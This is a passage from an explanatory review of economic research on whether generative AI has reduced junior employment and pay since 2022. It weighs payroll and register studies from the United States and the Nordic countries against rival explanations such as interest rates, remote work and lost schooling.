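If AI copies the figures, workers spend the whole day on legal questions. The 30 who can't answer those questions can no longer do the job, while the ten serve many more clients each. Few people can do the remaining work, so pay rises and employment falls.

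If AI works out the deductions instead, the preparers only copy figures and reassure clients, which thousands of people in the town could do. More of them enter the trade and pay falls, including for the ten experts, whose knowledge of the law no longer earns them extra. Employment rises only if lower prices attract enough new clients, which Autor and Thompson assume by setting the elasticity of demand above 1.

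The two economists tested the theory on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, then looked at which tasks had disappeared. Two groups of clerks that both lost routine work to computers illustrate the result. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
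|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from the accounting clerks and left them with problems that require training. They took over the inventory clerks' harder work, such as computing prices, and left them with counting and stocking. The same pattern held across occupations. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall when the lost tasks required little expertise, and the reverse tended to happen when they required a lot. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

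These data cover earlier computers rather than generative AI, but the theory helps explain why views about juniors and seniors conflict. People who expect seniors to benefit assume that AI takes over simple tasks, such as copying figures, while people who expect novices to catch up assume that it takes over expert ones, such as deciding deductions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that both can happen at once, because the same technology can make some occupations harder to enter and others easier. Even where novices benefit, they enter an occupation that pays less than it used to.

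### Why better novices may still not get hired

Suppose an experiment scores work out of 100. A novice scores 50 alone and 80 with AI, and an expert scores 90 alone and 95 with AI. AI shrinks the expert's lead from 40 points to 15, which is strong skill compression. Now suppose AI alone scores 78.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added to AI's own 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 80 | 2 |
| Expert | 90 | 95 | 17 |

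The experiment would measure a 30-point improvement in the novice's work with AI. An employer who can run AI on its own cares more about the last column, where the novice adds 2 points. If each point is worth $1,000 a year and AI costs almost nothing, the employer should pay at most $2,000 a year for the novice and $17,000 for the expert. The expert now adds more than eight times as much as the novice, whereas before AI the expert's work was worth less than twice as much, even though the two workers' finished work has become more alike.

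If AI alone scores only 30, perhaps because it can't open the firm's records or phone a client, the novice adds 50 points and the expert 65. Hiring more novices may then make sense, especially if experts cost much more. The effect on hiring therefore depends heavily on how AI scores without a person, but the main comparisons in these experiments are between people with AI and people without it.

Two of the studies offer clues about that missing score. The GPT-3 assistant in the customer-support study offered no suggestions in 30 to 40 per cent of chats, so it could not have replaced the agents. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, people who relied heavily on GPT-4.1 did well even if they put in little time or effort, which suggests that the model could do most of the task. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions, heavy users did substantially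 better only if they had also worked hard on the task. A person can even lower the score, as in a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments, cited by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Most of these experiments also began after an employer had chosen the workers. They can show that a weak support agent improves with AI, but not whether the firm would hire that agent again, choose someone cheaper or leave the post empty. And if agents solve 15 per cent more problems per hour, the firm needs fewer of them unless customers bring 15 per cent more problems.

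Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the kind of people the firm hired. They say that firms might respond to better novices by hiring more of them or by building AI that replaces them. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's earnings, so faster novices may have earned more at first, but the firm could later raise its targets. In 2023 Whitney Zhang told MIT News that the right policy would depend on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot, which the writing experiment could not show.

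## What employment records show about junior and senior workers since 2022

Employment records list workers' ages or job titles and the dates they joined and left, so unlike most of the experiments, they can show whom firms hire. Economists have searched these records in the United States and the Nordic countries for signs that AI is replacing junior workers. Most found that juniors in the occupations or firms most affected by AI have fallen behind since 2022. Senior workers have not suffered a similar loss, but there is little sign that they have gained much.

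### American payrolls up to June 2026

The most recent evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The paper includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new and failed firms don't distort the trends. That leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper groups these workers by age and sorts occupations into fifths by the exposure score β.

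The paper's main figure is the 19 per cent gap from the earlier difference-in-differences example, which compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with those in the other three. Nearly half of this relative gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. The same calculation gave 15 per cent with data up to July 2025, so the gap has since widened.

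Exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of the young workers at the start. Job losses among young workers in these occupations lowered overall young employment by roughly 6 percentage points, but growth in other occupations added about 4, so young employment fell by only 2 per cent. Total employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers have little effect on these totals because they are a small group, making up 7.4 per cent of employment in November 2022 in the version of the sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates each month.

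Employment at ages 35 to 49, by contrast, grew by about 10 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, similar to its growth elsewhere. Experience seems to have protected people from whatever is holding back younger workers. But if AI were making experienced workers much more valuable, their employment should probably have grown faster in exposed occupations than in others. The payroll records are therefore better evidence that AI takes junior work than that it strengthens senior workers.

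The employment records do not prove that AI caused the gap between junior and senior workers. The gap shrinks when economists control for education, and it is larger in these records than in national surveys. Employment of the two groups had also begun to diverge somewhat before ChatGPT was released.

### Fewer hires, mostly where AI automates work

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 at a firm can fall without any dismissals, because workers leave the age group when they turn 26. If a firm has 100 of these workers and 25 turn 26 each year, it needs to hire 25 graduates a year to keep the number at 100. If it hires only 20, it will have 95 a year later.

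Hiring at the ADP firms has slowed since 2022 for all ages, but a gap has opened between young people's hiring rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Layoffs do not explain the gap, since departures among young workers fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave each occupation two scores based on Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude. The automation score is higher where people hand tasks over to Claude, and the complementarity score is higher where they work through tasks with it. The table shows percentage-point differences in employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026. Its last two columns compare occupations one standard deviation apart on a score, which is a fairly large but not extreme difference.

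| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed | One standard deviation more automation | One standard deviation more complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

More automation is associated with much slower employment growth for the youngest workers. The association weakens with each older group and is statistically significant only up to age 30. Complementary use is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40, although the result for those over 50 is only marginally significant. Newer data on Claude use give similar results for both groups.

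This is the best sign in the payroll records that AI helps some experienced workers, but the gains are small. In the same calculation, employment of people over 50 grew about 3.7 points more slowly for each additional standard deviation of overall Claude use. The newer usage data are too imprecise to confirm or rule out that result.

The scores also cover only one company's product and don't measure whether the ADP firms use it. Differences between states give some indirect evidence of the effect of use. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least.

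### Sweden and Finland

Swedish data cover every employee, whereas ADP's clients are not a representative sample of American firms. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used the monthly reports in which Swedish employers list everyone on their payroll for the tax authority. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not show up as an effect of AI.

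In Sweden, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones by the first half of 2025. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. Those over 50 gained slightly, but that result depends more on how the economists measured exposure. Again the main cause was slower hiring, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish legal restrictions on dismissals might explain this pattern, but American firms, which can dismiss people much more easily, have also mostly cut hiring.

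The Swedish effect looks smaller than the American one. An earlier version of the ADP study, using data up to July 2025, found a relative decline of 13 per cent after also adjusting for changes affecting a whole firm. Later corrections to the data have made such adjusted estimates less stable, so the difference between the countries is uncertain.

Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen used a similar method on data for the whole Finnish population and found no comparable effect. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their own data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and the Swedish decline hardly changed. They suggest that Finnish firms may use AI less intensively, or that vocational training may lead young Finns into less exposed jobs, but they have not tested either idea. The Finnish result suggests that having many young people in exposed occupations is not enough to produce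 the decline.

### Whether firms that adopt AI cut junior jobs

An exposure score does not show whether a particular firm uses AI. If AI is reducing junior employment, the decline should probably be larger at firms that have adopted it. Three research teams have tested this, and their results conflict.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found such a decline in the United States. They used LinkedIn profiles of 65 million workers at 281,111 firms, collected by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. To find firms that had adopted AI, they searched nearly 199 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to identify those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one such advertisement. These firms had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at the others.

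Junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and those that did not from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. The loss was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015, with no visible change after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to attribute that growth to AI.

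The adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, while about 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in hiring as about 80 per cent, but they divide it by the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. An average adopter hires about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is closer to a quarter of its junior hiring. The smaller estimate also fits the employment result better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter comes to about 17 after six quarters, or 8 per cent of the roughly 220 juniors at an average adopter.

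Junior employment at these firms started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, even though most of them had not yet advertised for anyone to work on AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to make unnecessary, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. If firms overestimated how many posts AI would replace, some of that hiring could return.

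They also lined firms up by the date of their first AI advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. This supports a link with AI use, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that firms reduced junior employment in anticipation of AI, because the decline should then have started before the advertisement.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that junior employment rose at some firms that adopted AI. They work at Revelio and at Ramp, which processes firms' card and bill payments and so has records of what those firms pay AI suppliers. They linked these records to Revelio's employment data for 21,559 American firms, up to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They compared adopters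 mainly with firms that adopted later, because firms that never paid for AI had already been growing more slowly.

The third of adopters that spent the most per employee, about $34 a month on average, increased their total staff by 10 per cent and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent over the next two years. The remaining adopters spent about $3 per employee and showed no significant change in either.

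The heavy spenders were unusual firms, with only 27 employees on average. About ten of those were entry-level, so a 12 per cent increase is roughly one extra junior per firm. The median heavy spender had grown by 9 per cent in the year before it adopted AI. In 3 of the 11 earlier months that Kharazian and colleagues checked, the heavy spenders' staff numbers already differed significantly from those of later adopters. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire graduates at the same time without either causing the other.

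The lighter spenders had 193 employees on average, which makes them more like Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters. At these firms the entry-level share of staff fell by about half a percentage point and the managers' share rose by 0.7 points. Both research teams used the same Revelio grades to define juniors, so definitions do not explain why their results differ. The type of firm might explain it, since AI adoption may go with more junior hiring at small, fast-growing firms and with a shift towards senior staff at larger ones.

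Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that AI had almost no effect on pay or employment in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including law, journalism, accountancy and software development. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

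Chatbot users saw no change in earnings or hours compared with similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of daily users. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encourage chatbot use did not drive the fall. Their hiring, including of early-career workers, changed no differently from hiring elsewhere.

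This is strong evidence against the simple account that firms adopt AI and then stop recruiting beginners. But the comparison would miss some effects. Even at workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one for work, so Humlum and Vestergaard were partly comparing more AI use with less. If employers cut junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, those that have not adopted it may cut as much as those that have. The Danish data also end 18 months before the latest ADP figures, and the gap in the ADP firms has kept growing since. Something other than AI may be holding back young Danes.

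Humlum and Vestergaard did find that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. Many moved into IT support or office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. This fits Autor's hope that AI will let people do work that used to require scarce expertise. However, ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs. There were also too few switchers to raise the average earnings of chatbot users.

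### Pay and job changes

Lower demand for juniors could reduce their pay as well as their numbers, but the average pay of young workers could hide a cut. If firms stop hiring beginners, the young workers who remain are more experienced and better paid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew a little more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but not only for the young. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

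*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) found a much larger effect. It used Revelio's records of 138 million American workers to compare firms that employed many people in occupations exposed to AI just before ChatGPT's release with the least exposed fifth of firms. Relative to the least exposed firms, starting pay at the exposed firms fell by 6.3 per cent for juniors and 5.9 per cent for mid-level staff, while senior pay held steady. Juniors' share of new positions also fell, and the mid-level share rose by about as much.

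Revelio has no recorded salary for many of these positions, so it estimates one from details such as the job title, employer and location. The exposed firms also filled fewer of their new junior and mid-level positions with graduates, so starting pay may have fallen partly because firms hired different people, rather than because they offered the same people less. ADP records what firms actually pay, so its pay figures deserve more weight.

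They do not settle the matter, though. IESE Insight's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* reports updated results from the same economists for finance, professional services and similar sectors. It also cites official wage statistics that show a 4.9 per cent fall in pay in the highly exposed sectors. In the updated Revelio figures, pay fell by about 7.5 per cent for junior positions and 3.2 per cent for mid-level ones. The fall affected people of every age in low-ranked jobs, including those who had held them for years. If this is right, being in a low-ranked job puts a worker's pay at greater risk than being young does.

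The economists also found that people in highly exposed industries had become 3.0 percentage points less likely to leave their employer. Nearly all of this decline came from fewer people moving to another firm, and it happened at every age and level of seniority. It is consistent with the drop in departures in the ADP records. Fewer departures could hurt beginners indirectly, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when experienced staff stay. Some of the decline in junior hiring might then come from a general slowdown in job changes rather than from AI doing juniors' work.

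### Definitions of junior workers

These studies define juniors by age or by job grade. Revelio's algorithm assigns each position one of seven grades based on the job title, the employer, and the person's earlier career and age.

| Study | Juniors | More experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 | Five older age groups, the oldest 50 and over |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Ages 22–25 | Ages 31–49 and over 50 |
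| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Revelio grades 1–2 | Grades 3–7 |
| Azar and colleagues | Revelio grades 1–2 | Grades 3–4 (mid-level) and 5–7 (senior) |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Revelio grades 1–2 | Grades 3–7, with 4–7 counted as managers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Early-career workers in 11 occupations | Main results cover all career stages |

A worker can be junior by age but not by grade, or the reverse. Junior employment declined under both definitions, so the decline probably does not depend on which one researchers use. Findings about seniors are harder to compare, because the senior group whose employment held up in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data includes mid-level staff, whose starting pay fell in the study by Azar and colleagues.

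None of these data sets measures the quality of anyone's work. Hosseini and Lichtinger came closest by ranking juniors by the prestige of their university. Employment fell most among juniors from mid-ranked universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. If firms were simply replacing their weakest beginners with AI, one might expect the largest fall among juniors from the least prestigious universities. But prestige is only a rough guide to the quality of a graduate's work.

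The records also don't identify top professionals. Most of them are presumably among the senior workers, but they are too few to affect the averages much. If the best 3 per cent of workers aged 50 and over in the most exposed fifth of occupations all lost their jobs, employment in that group would fall by 3 per cent. The ADP estimate for this group has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so a loss of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. A sharp rise in demand for the same people would be equally hard to detect, especially if the extra pay came as bonuses or shares, which base pay excludes.

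## The case that AI is not the main cause of weak junior hiring

American graduates aged 22 to 27 had an unemployment rate of 5.6 per cent in March 2026, up from 3.6 per cent in March 2019, according to the New York Fed (2026). Sceptics accept that beginners are having a hard time but doubt that AI is the main reason. Several other changes affected the same jobs between 2020 and 2022, including a pandemic hiring boom, a sharp rise in interest rates, the spread of remote work and the closure of schools and universities.

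These causes are hard to tell apart because the jobs with high AI exposure scores are mostly done at a computer, often by people with degrees. If something else hurt those jobs after 2022, comparing more and less exposed occupations will make the harm look like an effect of AI.

### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them faster than it had in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these increases explain the slump in junior hiring better than AI does. Both work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but economists at the New York Fed have since found similar trends.

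Job advertisements and employment both seem to have fallen too soon for AI to be the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million American job advertisements and found that those for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply during the rest of that year. For young software engineers and customer-service workers, nearly half of the decline in employment in the ADP payroll records had happened by June 2023. Firms could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI released its version for large companies that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large American firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

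Junior and senior job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing juniors, junior ads should have fallen further. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports the same parallel decline using a different exposure score. The bank's economists also found that the gap between exposed and other occupations opened before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023.

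Both teams used the data company Lightcast's junior and senior labels for advertisements, and the result may depend on those labels. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) also used Lightcast data but counted advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience. By 2025 the share of such advertisements had fallen by about 3 percentage points more in occupations with high AI exposure than in those with low exposure. The work in junior jobs may have changed too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) found that firms cut AI-exposed work from their junior advertisements partly by rewriting the tasks. Firms made this change earlier in senior advertisements, mostly by advertising different jobs.

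Researchers writing in ProMarket used a similar gap in timing in Sweden, where the central bank raised rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. They found little evidence in job advertisements that ChatGPT caused the decline. Because they studied advertisements, their result does not directly contradict the Swedish payroll study above, which found a decline among young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation using estimates of how employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Occupations with more AI exposure tended to be less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Allowing for these differences hardly changed the gap in young people's employment. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may be a poor guide to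 software companies that used cheap borrowing to expand in 2021. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, tested the same explanation with government records that link workers to employers, and found that unexpected interest rate changes could account for at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025. Rates have stabilised and then fallen, but the gap in the ADP records has kept growing.

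The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, back to about that level by November 2022, and about 17 points below it by June 2026. A return to normal would account for about 13 points of the 30-point fall, but not the other 17.

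An overshoot is possible without AI. Suppose a firm needs 40 analysts and hires 10 a year to replace those who leave. In 2021 it hires 20 and has 50. If a year later it again needs only 40, it can hire nobody as 10 leave, and it will have fewer beginners than before the boom. This effect should fade as the extra analysts leave, but the gap was still growing more than three years after it passed zero.

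The boom was especially strong in technology, and from 2022 a change in American tax law stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. But the gap stayed much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations or technology firms, so a slump in technology alone does not explain it.

The same economists have conceded part of the argument about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared occupations within the same firm, as the Swedish payroll study did, and found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that the earlier fall was probably due at least partly to other causes. Within-firm estimates are less stable than the simple gap, but if the later date is right, it also weakens the objection that firms had no time to adopt AI.

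### Signs of trouble before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment benefit records to estimate the monthly risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk is usually much lower in groups more exposed to AI, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. After the release, the risk in exposed groups levelled off instead of rising faster. The change closely followed interest rates, and once the researchers controlled for rates, the period after ChatGPT's release had no significant additional effect.

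However, early 2022 was an unusually good time for these workers, and their later risk was close to its pre-pandemic level. Benefit records also miss most graduates who never got a first job, so Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. These graduates were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the market was weak for graduates in general. The profiles cover only jobs started by December 2024, so they cannot show whether AI has made things worse since.

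Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms might have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. Frank and colleagues doubt that this explains the early decline. They note that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, became publicly available in June 2022, but most legal and office work had no comparable tool at the time. They also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities became more convinced that it could automate white-collar work but did not change their hiring plans.

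Tucker found a sharper break at ChatGPT's release. Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately in the most exposed industries, and their employment there fell by 12 per cent over the next ten quarters, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Some shifts began earlier, around the start of the pandemic. Interest rates do not explain an immediate drop well, but neither does AI, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

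The hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but mainly because the number of young workers had shrunk. A firm that used to hire 30 beginners a year for a junior staff of 100 has the same hiring rate if it now hires 24 for a junior staff of 80.

### Remote work

Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff, and they learn partly by watching colleagues and asking questions. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes beginners a worse investment, because supervision takes longer and learning slows down. Suppose a junior does work worth $70,000 a year but takes up a tenth of a senior's time, and the senior's work is worth $200,000 a year. Before subtracting the junior's pay, the firm gains $50,000. If remote supervision takes a fifth of the senior's time, the firm gains only $30,000, and it also waits longer for the junior to become a trained senior.

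Some direct evidence supports this mechanism. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3 per cent more feedback, and younger and newer staff benefited most.

Lambert and Schindler tested whether remote work could explain weak junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations rank in a similar order on AI exposure and remote work, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Separately, each factor predicted that juniors' share of new hires would fall by about 5 percentage points more in occupations with high scores than in those with low scores. When the researchers included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

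Separating the effect of remote work from that of AI requires jobs that are high in either remote work or AI exposure but low in the other. Family therapists can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers have high exposure but work on site. If remote work is the problem, hiring of new therapists should be falling, and if AI is the problem, hiring of new tellers should be. Few occupations provide this contrast, because jobs that can be done remotely also tend to be highly exposed to AI.

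Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards senior workers more than comparable firms did. They had no equally direct measure of AI use. A crude AI score can predict hiring less well than a more accurate remote-work score even if AI affects hiring, but in their simulations the AI score had to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

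The New York Fed article *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) similarly estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Fortune (2026) reports that in jobs people can do remotely, the unemployment rate of young graduates rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while the rate for those aged 29 and over fell slightly. In jobs that people must do in person, there was little gap between the age groups. The comparison ends in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

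When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, the payroll gap narrowed only slightly. Even when they followed the other team's method as closely as they could, AI exposure predicted a fall in juniors' share of new hires. The teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles, or because the former defined juniors by age and the latter by job grade. The payroll gap also appears among jobs that people cannot do from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

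Remote work and AI may also act together. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks that machines could take on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Some of the apparent effect of remote work could therefore be an effect of AI at the same firms.

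### Education as a rival cause or AI's route

People aged 22 to 25 in 2026 were teenagers when the pandemic closed schools and universities. If they learned less as a result, employers may have become more reluctant to hire them for graduate jobs, whether or not AI could do the work. Their reluctance would look like an effect of AI, because graduate jobs tend to be highly exposed to it. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 per cent of workers have degrees.

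Education is the only rival explanation that greatly changes the payroll result. The table compares employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Each row after the first compares occupations that are similar on the factor listed. The intervals are based on the standard errors that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report.

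| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

The final estimate, which accounts for all three factors, is not statistically significant. Its interval includes both zero and the original estimate of −17.9, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish a large gap from no gap.

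It is also unclear whether the comparison should adjust for education, because two different explanations would produce the same table. If lost schooling made graduates less attractive to employers, education is a *confounder*, meaning an outside cause that happens to go along with AI exposure. Adjusting for it then removes a false effect, and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI replaces the codified knowledge that degrees provide, education is part of how AI affects jobs. Adjusting for it would then remove some of AI's real effect, just as a study of whether rain causes road accidents would miss some of rain's effect if it compared only equally wet roads. In that case, the larger estimate would be better.

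Other evidence only partly supports this case. Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so damage to graduates' education cannot be the whole explanation. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell more generally and differed less by exposure, which would fit something having hurt graduates as a group.

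Frank and colleagues tested whether AI had devalued what graduates learned, using course syllabuses to estimate how much of their education covered tasks that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs sooner than other graduates. This counts against devaluation, although the effect was small, the syllabuses dated from 2017 or earlier, and students choose their own courses. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the pay premium for schooling fell in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that AI did make education less valuable there.

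### A general slowdown in hiring

A hiring freeze hurts beginners even if firms treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which firms hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them. Employment records would therefore show a loss only among the youngest workers.

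American firms have been hiring and dismissing fewer people since 2022. *Class of 2026* (2026), a report by EPI, a think tank that studies workers' conditions, names the low rate of hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. According to LinkedIn figures cited by Iscenko and Curto Millet, entry-level hiring in July 2025 was 23 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, but overall hiring was also down 18 per cent.

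Ageing alone would not open a gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and those in other jobs. But the exposed jobs might depend more on new hires in this age group, because graduates usually start work at 22 or later, while many others start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possibility and found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

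Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure scores to government records from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. For each recession and for the recent period, they measured how far employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries fell behind that in other industries, beyond any similar change among people aged 35 to 44. The shortfall was about 15 per cent in the first recession and its aftermath, 18 per cent in the second, and 16 per cent in the recent period. Generative AI did not cause the earlier shortfalls, so a shortfall of this size can occur without it.

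But in both earlier downturns, employment in exposed industries fell among older workers as well as young ones. In the recent period, it fell by about 13 per cent for young workers and held steady or rose slightly for older workers. A hiring slowdown with few layoffs could produce that pattern, and so could AI that replaces junior work.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens compared several causes of young adults' difficulties. They attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. This differs from AI replacing workers, because a firm that wants beginners who can use AI has raised its entry requirements but may still need a person for the job.

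### How far the payroll gap appears in national surveys

ADP's clients are not typical of all employers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment at the ADP firms grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which is not statistically significant.

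The two sources' results are much closer for white-collar industries. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP records and 21.3 in the survey. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed occupations did worse than others at the ADP firms but much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain part of the overall difference. Without the weights, the survey gap grows to 4.7 points.

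The ADP figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole economy, but the decline in white-collar services seems real. Interest rates rather than AI could explain that decline, because Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to rates.

### What employers say

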